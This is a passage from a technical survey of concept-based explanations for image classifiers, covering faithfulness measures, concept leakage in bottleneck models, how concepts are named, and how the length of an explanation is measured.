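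Defenders of the older methods can fairly object to how SURF treats classes. ICE and CRAFT find the concepts for "piano" from images that the network classifies as pianos. SURF also uses those concepts to compute a piano logit for every photograph of an aeroplane, although they weren't fitted to aeroplanes. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main cause of the large errors. Explaining what in a photograph raised the piano logit doesn't require the other 100 classes. But explaining why the network predicted "piano" rather than "organ" requires the logits for both, and the probability of "piano" depends on the logits for all the classes.

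CRAFT may also score poorly because SURF uses its importances as weights. These importances are Sobol indices, which are never negative, so their sum can hardly ever indicate that an attribute is absent. This likely explains why, when the task was to identify which attributes a face has, CRAFT's surrogate was right only 19.6% of the time, far worse than tossing a coin. The result is a poor test of whether the Sobol ranking is correct, but it does show the risk of adding the indices up.

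SURF also covers only the last layer. Earlier layers affect the output in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce, and extending the measure to them is an open problem. Even at the last layer, an explanation can score perfectly without being useful. The perfect explanation in the check amounts to "this is a piano because it scores high on the piano direction". Kumar and Ahuja therefore want SURF reported alongside a measure of how well people can understand the concepts.

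### What a list of concepts is supposed to mean

A list of important concepts can mean several things. Suppose a network gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph with a bed, pillows and a lamp. Removing the lamp lowers the probability to 0.7. Removing only the bed or only the pillows changes nothing, because each can substitute for the other, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.1.

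| Explanation | Probability if only this remains | Probability if only this is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Lamp | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The bed is the better answer if a good explanation names what is enough to produce the prediction, while the lamp is better if it names what the prediction depends on.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between either of them and a third test of whether the contributions predict how much the output changes when the input changes. They wrote about input features, but the argument applies equally well to concepts. In their view, inaccurate measures are not the reason for the disagreement. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, and nobody can check its accuracy before deciding what it means.

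US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". The notice is meant partly to discourage discrimination and partly to show applicants where they fell short. A regulator looking for discrimination would want to know what the refusal depended on, but the applicant may care more about which changes would be enough to reverse it.

### Weights, rules and trees on one scale

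SURF adds up importances, so it can't score a rule such as "bed and no sink", which has none. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that can in principle cover any format. Let x be the input, f(x) the model's prediction and x′ another input from the same collection.

consistency = probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x

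sufficiency = probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is also true of x′

Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole method. (Some researchers also use "sufficiency" for the test that keeps only the important features, which is a different thing.)

In an example collection of 100 photographs, the bedroom classifier labels 45 "bedroom". Forty photographs show a bed and no sink, and the classifier labels 38 of those "bedroom". The other two have weak scores, like the earlier photograph on which the rule and the classifier disagreed. The table gives scores for four explanations of the original photograph's "bedroom" label.

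| Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only: bed 3, lamp 1, sink −2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Contributions: 2.7, 0.6, −0.2, constant −1.5 | 1 | unclear |
| Rule: bed and no sink | 1 | 0.95 |
| Tree path: bed? yes; sink? no | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The weights are the same for every photograph, so they don't help identify which photographs are bedrooms. The contributions do much better because they determine the logit. Any photograph with these contributions has a logit of 1.6. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that explanations based on Shapley values have perfect consistency for this reason.

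The guarantee no longer holds if the explanation leaves something out. In the earlier example with two concept directions, the activations (2, 2) and (1, 3) each had contributions of 0 and 0.5, but their logits were 0.5 and −0.25, so two inputs with the same explanation had opposite predictions. As for sufficiency, it isn't clear what it would mean for "2.7 from the bed" to be true of a different photograph.

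A rule's main advantage here is that it is easy to check on another photograph. The rule "bed and no sink" is true of 40 photographs and gives the right answer for 38. Its consistency is higher than 38 out of 40 because a method that explains the actual prediction wouldn't produce this rule for the two exceptions.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, using an anchor for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model made the same prediction for all 2,364 people who received that anchor. The anchor was true of 7,438 people, and the model made the same prediction for 95% of them. This percentage is the anchor's sufficiency, which for anchors is the same as precision. A stricter anchor reached 98% but was true of only 1,690 people.

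With a tree, every photograph that fits a path receives that path as its explanation, so consistency and sufficiency are always equal. Both are closely related to fidelity, the kind of figure reported for ACDTE's trees. On this path the tree answers "bedroom" and disagrees with the classifier on 2 of the 40 photographs, or 5%. Consistency averaged over all 40 is 0.905, an error of 9.5%. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this error is always between one and two times the share of disagreements, provided that the tree gives the classifier's most common answer on each path.

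So an accurate set of contributions has the right amounts, an accurate rule gives conditions that are sufficient for the prediction, and an accurate tree gives the same answers as the network. None of this shows that the network uses the named concepts. As with surrogates, if beds and pillows always appear together, "pillows and no sink" scores the same as "bed and no sink".

Consistency can also be perfect by construction. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that estimates how much a person or place would benefit from a treatment, such as economic aid to a region seen in satellite images. The model generates a rule for the input, finds the training examples that satisfy the rule, and computes its estimate from them. Two inputs with the same rule get the same estimate, so consistency was close to 100%. Post hoc methods such as LORE, anchors and LIME, applied to an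 ordinary network, mostly scored very low. But a neural network chooses the rule, as in the Deep Concept Reasoner, and consistency doesn't measure whether that choice was justified.

### When nobody can check

Low consistency scores can be misleading, because consistency can only be estimated from explanations that occur more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues tried a method that "explains" a film review by highlighting every word. Its true consistency is 1, since identical reviews get identical predictions, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews were identical. For Shapley values on the income data, the estimate rose from 0.02 with exact values to 0.95 after coarse rounding. Some of the low scores for post hoc methods may have a similar cause.

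More data improves the estimate of consistency only if explanations repeat. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both the model and its own explanation, the estimate took 4,300 examples to reach 0.9, although the true value was 1. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a method with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5.

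The scores also depend on who is in the data. When the income data was split into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent method in one group and Shapley values in the other. A bank that checked its explanations on last year's applicants would have to check them again if the mix of applicants changed.

Checking explanations is harder for outsiders, such as rejected applicants who pool their decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that such an audit can require a very large number of queries, especially when inputs have many features. For complex models, a provider that gives each person only a prediction and an explanation could make up the explanations without users being able to find out.

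## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

An explanation can match a network's computation exactly and still mislead, because someone has to name the numbers in that computation and the names can be wrong. If the score labelled "bed" responds to pillows, for example, the weighted sum, the rule "bed and no sink" and the tree's first question will all wrongly indicate a bed in a photograph of a sofa covered in cushions. Switching from weights to rules doesn't fix the error and may make it harder to notice, because a rule turns a doubtful score of 0.55 into a plain "bed". Measuring fidelity, consistency and sufficiency doesn't reveal the error either if the same score decides whether a photograph counts as having a bed.

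### One network, two explanations

Many post hoc methods learn their concepts from a separate collection of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene classifier. For each collection, they fitted a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the classifier's predictions. The table lists the concepts with the largest weights.

| Scene | Concepts from ADE20k | Concepts from Pascal |
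|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Methods that look inside the network also gave different results with different datasets. Network Dissection assigned very different concepts to 60 of the 123 units compared. It labeled one unit a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

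They also computed TCAV's concept directions for 32 concepts from each collection. Within its own collection, a direction ranked an image with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time on average. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the directions differ because the collections' contents do. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A direction that separates images with dogs from the rest may partly detect whatever else often appears with dogs in that collection. Contributions calculated from the two directions will also differ, even for the same photograph.

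Bottleneck models have a similar problem when a language model proposes the concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 wrote a second list of concepts for ImageNet, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with 71.95% for the first list. The concepts and weights in the explanations could be quite different, however, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either set of explanations.

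Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied the problem with drawings of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts they knew. They trained concept detectors on a frozen network's activations, using different examples and labels, and then trained a last layer to classify the drawings from the concept scores. For comparison, they also replaced the last layer with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

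| Source of the concept examples or labels | Concepts detected correctly | Accuracy with trained last layer | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings from the task, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Drawings from the task, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Drawings from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
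| Drawings from the task, labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The detectors trained on abstract patterns were right 98% of the time on those patterns, but only 77% on the drawings. The trained last layer hid this drop completely. Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out, unlike systematic errors such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, but its detectors still reached 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so "no" is usually right.

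Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the activations of the concept examples from those of the task images. The better it separates them, the less the concept detectors can be trusted on the task. In the experiments with drawings, this measure correlated at more than 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

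Explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests the network detects the bed first and infers the room from it. That is hard to believe if the network is better at recognising bedrooms than beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. A perfect detector would score 100%.

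The concepts commonly used to explain scenes had a median score of 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) using toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The direction named "bathtub" may mostly detect bathrooms.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The scene scores come from a network trained to classify scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers added to a network trained on ImageNet. Using features from a scene network for the concept classifiers made no significant difference. A network might also represent a concept in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but they don't regard doing so as proof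 that an explanation is correct. People also missed more than a quarter of the concepts present, even when they had only eight to look for.

### What a score of 0.6 can carry

In a concept bottleneck model, the output depends on the concept scores, but a score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model must tell bedrooms from hospital wards, and its only concept is "bed". Every photograph contains a bed, so knowing whether there is one doesn't help. But the model gives beds in bedrooms a score of 0.9 and beds in wards a score of 0.6, because metal rails lower the score. The last layer can then learn to classify every photograph correctly by answering "ward" whenever the score is below 0.75.

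The explanation for an image of a hospital ward is "bed: 0.6", which a reader will probably take to mean that the bed is hard to see. If the bed is in plain view and the reader corrects the score to 1, the model's prediction changes to "bedroom".

This is leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

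where y is the class, c is the true yes-or-no value of the concept, ĉ is its score, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. If bedrooms and wards are equally common, knowing that there is a bed leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the score leaves none. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, all the information needed to classify the photograph.

Leakage can be this severe in practice. Ragkousis and Parbhoo described handwritten digits by properties such as thickness, length and slant, each small, medium or large. A model that received only yes-or-no values for these concepts identified 46% of the digits. When they trained the detectors and the classifier jointly and let the classifier use the detectors' scores, accuracy rose to 98%. The accuracy of the concepts fell from 90% to 83%, so the improvement can't have come from measuring thickness or slant better.

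Joint training makes leakage easy because the detectors can adapt to the classifier. But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that earlier work had also found leakage when the detectors were trained before the classifier. Accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore compares how well a simple classifier predicts the class from the model's concept scores and from the true concept labels. If the scores work better, they contain information about the class that the true labels don't.

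*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two related measures: the extra information that a concept's score carries about the class, and the extra information that it carries about other concepts. When *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied them to four model designs, the class measure was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's result was low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from the concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful to a reader only if the concepts also determine the output.

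Another test is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. If the model still classifies well, it must be getting information about the class from something other than the concepts' meanings. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this and another test and found strong leakage in the label-free model, whose last layer could predict the class from the exact values of the concept scores.

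### Random concepts

With enough concepts, the names hardly matter for accuracy. Take the earlier activation (4, 2), with last-layer weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and a logit of 1.5. Choose two arbitrary directions, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and call them "lamp" and "sink". Multiplying the activation by each direction gives a lamp score of 4 + 4 = 8 and a sink score of 12 + 2 = 14. The original logit is then

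−0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 14 = 1.5.

The same two weights also reproduce the logit for every other activation, because −0.25(1, 2) + 0.25(3, 1) equals the original weights, (0.5, −0.25). The explanation is exact even though the names "lamp" and "sink" are meaningless.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove in *VLG-CBM* that, with k random directions and an activation of d numbers, the upper limit on the average squared error in the logit is proportional to 1 − k/d, and the error is zero once k reaches d. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that fewer directions may be enough in practice, because real activations tend to vary in far fewer than d independent ways. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

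Earlier experiments had pointed to this. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes models that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using concepts defined by random boundaries in the space of images. As the number of concepts grew, accuracy approached the 99% that a similar model reached from the pixels. De Santis and colleagues cite a similar finding that random words can match the accuracy of concepts chosen by people or language models when there are enough words and every class can use all of them.

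### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the last layer. In the ward example, 0.6 and 0.9 both become "bed", and the hidden signal disappears. Rounding also lowers accuracy. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of 112 bird concepts, a decision tree identified 47% of the birds from yes-or-no values and 56% from scores, while an ordinary network identified 84%.

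*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) also found that rounding substantially hurt a standard bottleneck model on birds. It hardly affected hybrid models, which have another path from the image to the output. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classes such paths as a form of leakage, since information can bypass the concepts.

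Rounding doesn't help if the "bed" detector responds to pillows. If the detector wrongly answers "no bed" in every ward, a last layer trained on its answers can still learn that "no bed" means "ward". Training the last layer on the true concept labels prevents this, as in Koh and colleagues' independent models.

Rules extracted from a network with leakage can also disagree with the network's predictions. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested Barbiero and colleagues' entropy-based network with incomplete sets of concepts. The rules matched the network's predictions only 78% of the time on digits, 47% on birds and 56% on whether intensive-care patients would survive. On birds, the network was 65% accurate and its rules 42%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute the gap to the missing concepts, which left some inputs matching the rules for several classes.

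Their own method uses a tree to show where leakage occurs. They first build the tree from the true yes-or-no labels. At the end of each path, they check whether the scores of the concepts already on that path can split the remaining images further. They keep the same minimum number of images per group, so any new split must come from the extra information in the scores. The reduction in uncertainty measures the leakage at that split.

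In one case, the available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them with a split on whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was below 70%. The detector may have been reacting to something other than the breast, even though the split appears to describe it. The tree shows the user where to be suspicious but does not identify the hidden information.

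Confining leakage to a few branches also loses most of the accuracy that leakage would add. The extended tree identified 47.4% of the birds, compared with 46.5% for the yes-or-no tree and 55.6% for a tree that could use scores throughout. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found less leakage as they added concepts, so a more complete list of concepts is probably a better remedy where one is available. Their full trees also become hard to inspect on very large datasets.

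A third remedy is a sparser last layer, which uses only a few concepts for each class. The table shows the accuracies Srivastava and colleagues reported with an average of five concepts per class.

| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
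| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Real concepts usually do clearly better than random ones at this level of sparsity. But on birds with ResNet-18, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points, perhaps because the network's activations already separated the species well.

VLG-CBM's lead seems to depend on how it labels concepts. It labels a concept as present only in images of classes for which a language model suggested it. De Santis and colleagues point out that learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the class. When they replaced its bird concepts with random words, VLG-CBM still nearly matched the original network using one or two concepts per prediction. Labelling every concept across all the images removed this advantage, and accuracy fell substantially.

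De Santis and colleagues' model did better with its concepts than with random words when it used three to five per decision, but the difference largely disappeared at ten or more. Sparsity therefore reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) adds that sparsity can't stop a model from misusing one class's concepts to predict another. Its proposed model makes a series of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, and gains less accuracy from random concepts than an ordinary bottleneck model does.

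### Whether the detector looks in the right place

A detector for wing colour should respond to the wing. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested whether concept detectors respond to the right body part, using the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues and models that record where in the image each concept score comes from. It counted how often a concept's strongest response was near that part.

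When all birds of a species had the same concept labels, the models correctly located 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. They predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. Since the head identifies the species, and the species determines every label, a model can predict wing colour from the head alone. When each photograph had its own labels, the results were more balanced, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

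Training concept detectors on images in which each concept's region is marked can help them find the right part of the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) introduces a model trained this way. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, its detectors pointed to the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three earlier models. Removing the training on regions sharply reduced this accuracy. However, marking regions takes more work than labelling whole images.

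*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes a test that changes the image inside and outside a concept's region and records how the score changes. As with heatmaps, a score can depend on the right region but track the wrong concept. In the paper's example, a detector for "red fruit" has learned to detect round fruit instead.

### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

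One can also find the concepts a network already represents and then name them, instead of choosing names first and hoping the network can detect the concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP's image network. Because CLIP represents images and words in the same space, each concept direction can be named with the closest of 20,000 common English words.

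In a user study, people found these concepts more coherent than CLIP's individual units, and their names generally more accurate than the units' names. Concepts far from any word in the list were less coherent, so a large distance to the nearest word can be a sign of an incoherent concept.

A concept's name also depends on which words are in the vocabulary. Two concepts were both named "bridges" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, which gave them different names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A reader who saw "prague" in an explanation would reasonably conclude that the network had recognised the city.

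Better evidence that the names are accurate comes from using them to choose which concepts to keep or remove. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds always on water. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised its accuracy for land birds on water from 71% to 87%, and for water birds on land from 58% to 71%. Removing the bird-related concepts lowered both accuracies to about 29%. The names were evidently good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, though this doesn't show that each name was right.

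De Santis and colleagues treat the names GPT-4.1 gives their concepts as hypotheses, so they train new detectors on its labels instead of using the autoencoder's scores. On birds, the detectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a version of VLG-CBM that also labelled every concept across all the images. The two figures are not strictly comparable because each model was tested on its own concepts. Some names for skin-lesion concepts referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting meant to show it where to look.

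### Auditing the scores

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether concept scores respond to relevant evidence and are unaffected by irrelevant changes. The method blacks out parts of an image, records how each score changes, and fits a small model that uses the missing parts to predict the change. It was tested on 40 retinal photographs from four collections, with lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc as the concepts. The scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model, which answered questions about the photographs.

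The results differed by concept as well as by model. The vision-language model's score for blood vessels changed more when more of the relevant evidence was missing, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across the four collections. For lesions, the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.45 and could have been due to chance. MedSAM's correlations for lesions were higher, at 0.41 to 0.62, but were statistically significant in only two collections.

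Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to each photograph and measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). With a date, the overlap for MedSAM's optic disc was 0.96 to 0.98. With a logo, it fell to 0.45 in one collection, and MedSAM's overlap for blood vessels was 0.25 to 0.43.

The vision-language model's lesion explanations barely changed when a date appeared, with an overlap of 0.98 to 1.00, but they had also responded only weakly to the removal of lesions. Stability alone is therefore poor evidence that a concept means what its name says, since a detector whose output didn't depend on the image would be perfectly stable. The audit is also coarse, because it divides each photograph into only about seven regions, and a small lesion fills only part of one.

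## How long must an explanation be?

Shorter explanations take less work to check, because someone has to confirm that each concept matches its name. They also leave less room for leakage. But a network may use hundreds of concepts for a single output. Omitting most of them would misrepresent that network, so a short, accurate explanation requires a network that uses fewer concepts. Researchers disagree about how much is lost by keeping explanations short, partly because they measure length in different ways.

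### Measuring length

For a weighted sum, the usual measure of length is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class, averaged over the classes. The bedroom formula has three such concepts.

De Santis and colleagues object that this measure is too strict when there are few classes. With three classes and an average of five weights each, a model can use at most 15 concepts altogether. Yet a single class may need many. A pineapple can be peeled or growing in a field, and one photograph needs the concepts for only one of those. They therefore count the concepts that matter to one output. They rank the concepts by the size of their contributions, ignoring the signs, and find the smallest n for which

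(sum of the n largest contributions) ≥ τ · (sum of all contributions).

This n is the number of contributing concepts, which they average over all images and classes after setting τ to 0.95. In the bedroom photograph, the absolute values of the contributions 2.7, 0.6 and −0.2 add up to 3.5. The bed supplies 77% of that total, and the bed and lamp together supply 94%. The photograph therefore has three contributing concepts when τ is 0.95, two when it is 0.9 and one when it is 0.75.

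The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the contributions are spread. With the d sizes sorted from smallest to largest, and S as their sum,

G = 1 − 2 · Σ (vₖ / S) · (d − k + 0.5) / d.

The index is 0 when all contributions are equal and approaches 1 when one concept in a long list makes the only contribution. The bedroom photograph scores 0.48. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied the index to explanations, and *H-Sets* (2026) still uses it to score how easy explanations of image classifiers are to understand.

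*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) recommends the Gini index as the only measure it examined that meets all six of its criteria. One criterion makes the index a poor guide to length, because it requires the score to stay the same when every entry is repeated. An explanation with contributions of 2.7, 0.6 and −0.2 scores 0.48, and listing each contribution twice leaves the score unchanged, although there is twice as much to read. Adding 34 concepts that contribute nothing to the original three raises the score to 0.96, although the reader sees the same three numbers. Entropy, which *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) uses alongside the Gini index, rises by 1 bit when every contribution is listed twice.

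Researchers usually measure a rule's length by rewriting it as a list of alternatives and counting the terms. For example, "bed and (lamp or no sink)" becomes "(bed and lamp) or (bed and no sink)", which has four terms. For trees, they count the splits or measure the depth, which is the largest number of splits that any input passes through.

| Measure | For the class "bedroom" | For this photograph |
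|---|---|---|
| Concepts with non-zero weight | 3 | – |
| Contributing concepts (τ = 0.95) | – | 3 |
| Gini index | – | 0.48 |
| Terms in the rule | 4 | 2 |
| Tree | 3 splits | 2 questions |

The rule looks longer than the tree in the table because it is written in a way that mentions the bed twice, while the tree tests for it once. Listing the tree's paths to "bedroom" gives an equivalent rule with five terms, "(bed and no sink) or (bed and sink and lamp)". The units also differ, because the reader only has to answer yes or no for each term but has to weigh each contribution, which is a number, against other numbers.

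### Short rules against trees

In 2021, Barbiero and colleagues tested how short rules can be by comparing their entropy-based layer, which makes concepts compete for influence on each class, with decision trees and Bayesian rule lists. Bayesian rule lists collect frequent combinations of conditions and then choose among them statistically. The four tasks were to predict whether patients would survive intensive care, whether a country was an electoral democracy, whether a handwritten digit was even, and which of 200 species a bird belonged to.

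They used six measures: the model's accuracy, the accuracy of its rules, the number of terms, the fidelity of the rules to the model, the time needed to obtain the rules, and consistency. Consistency is how often the same concepts reappear in the rules when the model is trained five times on different parts of the data. In the table, "network" means the entropy-based network, and "black box" means an ordinary neural network.

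| Task | Accuracy (network / tree / black box) | Terms (network / tree / rule list) | Consistency (network / tree / rule list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.05% / 77.53% / 77.81% | 3.5 / 66.6 / 57.7 | 29% / 40% / 30% |
| Democracies | 94.51% / 85.61% / 94.53% | 3.1 / 30.2 / 145.7 | 46% / 72% / 73% |
| Digits | 99.81% / 99.75% / 99.72% | 50.0 / 47.5 / 1,352.3 | 100% / 42% / 100% |
| Birds | 92.95% / 81.62% / 93.10% | 3.7 / 45.9 / 8.9 | 36% / 21% / 43% |

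On birds, the entropy-based network nearly matched the black box, and its rules averaged fewer than four terms. The rule for the rhinoceros auklet has two, medium size and buff legs. Some rules are longer, though. The least flycatcher's has ten terms, eight of which are for features that the bird lacks.

The number of terms in a rule can be misleading. For the digits, the rule for "even" has 50 terms because, for each even digit, it names that digit and rules out the other nine, as in "zero and not one and not two", and so on. Anyone who knows that a digit can't be two digits at once would shorten the rule to "zero, two, four, six or eight".

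Short rules can also be unstable. On the democracy data, consistency was 72% for the trees and 46% for the entropy-based network, so retraining the network would often produce a different reason for the same answer. The rules' brevity may be part of the cause, though Barbiero and colleagues did not test this. Many of the 82 indicators of democracy probably overlap, since countries with fair elections tend to have free association too. If a network keeps only three or so, many different sets could work equally well, whereas a tree with 30 terms can include more of the indicators.

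The rule lists were at least as consistent as the entropy-based rules on every task, and they were slightly more accurate. But they took about three days to produce on the bird data, compared with about three minutes for the entropy-based network and eight seconds for the tree.

### A tree that is the model

Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees to a height of 5 on the three yes-or-no tasks, to keep the rules comparable in length, and to 30 on birds, because there were so many species. The 85.61% accuracy on democracies therefore comes from trees that could apply at most five tests to each example, and the benchmark has no result for taller trees on that task.

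Limiting a decision tree's depth can make it more accurate. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compared trees limited to a depth of 4 with trees allowed to reach 20, and the deeper trees did worse on both measures of accuracy. But a low limit can't work for distinguishing 200 bird species, because five yes-or-no questions have only 32 possible sets of answers.

The limit did not make the rules equally long either. The tree's rule had 30 terms and the network's had 3. Most of that gap comes from counting the terms on all of the tree's paths, which repeats the early questions on each one. To see why the tree called one country a democracy, a reader needs only a single path of at most five conditions, which is not much longer than the network's rule.

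The comparison of accuracies also favours the network. A path through a tree shows what the model did, but the entropy-based rules are extracted from a network and sometimes disagree with it. On democracies, the rules matched the network's answer 91% of the time. The 94.51% figure is the accuracy of the network, not that of the rules the reader sees.

A fairer comparison is between the entropy-based rules and the trees' rules, which Barbiero and colleagues scored by F1, averaged over the classes. The entropy-based rules scored 89.9 on democracies and the trees' rules 85.5, and on birds the scores were 95.2 and 89.4. The network's lead on these two tasks is about half as large as in the accuracy figures, although F1 and accuracy are different scales. In intensive care, the trees' rules scored higher, 69.2 to 66.9.

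### How many rules an exact copy needs

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a small network into exact rules, which give the same answer as the network on every possible input. The method works because ReLU units, the most common kind of hidden unit, output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum. If all the inputs are categories, such as colours or age bands, the method can list the input combinations that switch each unit on or off and carry these conditions forward from layer to layer.

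Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. After simplification, its two hidden units are

u = max(0, 3 · red + larger − 3)

v = max(0, red + larger − 1),

where "red" is 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and "larger" is 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. The output is "ripe" if u + v − 1 is at least 0. A red tomato of medium size gives u = 1 and v = 1, so the total is 1. A small or yellow tomato gives zero for both units and a total of −1. The exact rules are "red and medium" and "red and big". A person would say "red and not small", but each rule can only assign particular values to features, so one idea takes two rules.

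Lal and Mithal then converted networks with two hidden layers of six and three units, trained on tables with six to nine features. They also pruned each list, keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example. The exact lists have 100% fidelity, and the last two columns give the fidelity of the pruned lists.

| Task | Exact rules | Pruned rules | Fidelity on all test cases | Fidelity on the network's mistakes |
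|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable car | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Although these networks are tiny, the exact rules for the income network number in the thousands. A list of every distinct high earner in the training data would have only 1,793 entries, about a seventh as many, though it would not cover new people. Pruning drastically shortens the list of income rules with little loss. On the nursery and car data, it removes few rules, but the remaining ones fail on almost half of the network's mistakes, which are the cases someone debugging the network most wants explained.

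An explanation of a single prediction can be much shorter. A person whom the network classifies as a high earner needs only the one rule that applies, which has at most nine conditions because there are nine features. With hundreds of concepts, even one such rule could be very long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a loan approval that takes six conditions to guarantee. Two of them, on income and debt, might be enough if the reader accepts that 2% of matching applicants would be refused. They prefer to fix the number of conditions in advance and minimise this error, whereas anchors fix the precision. They prove that minimising the error exactly is intractable for neural networks, so their method minimises a related error that is easier to estimate.

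### Accuracy against the number of concepts

If a model is built around concepts, shortening its explanations can leave them exact but lowers the model's accuracy. De Santis and colleagues measured this loss by training each model at several levels of sparsity. The table shows accuracy with five contributing concepts, followed by the average accuracy over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 concepts.

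| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% / 74.2% | 72.8% / 75.5% | 72.2% / 73.6% |
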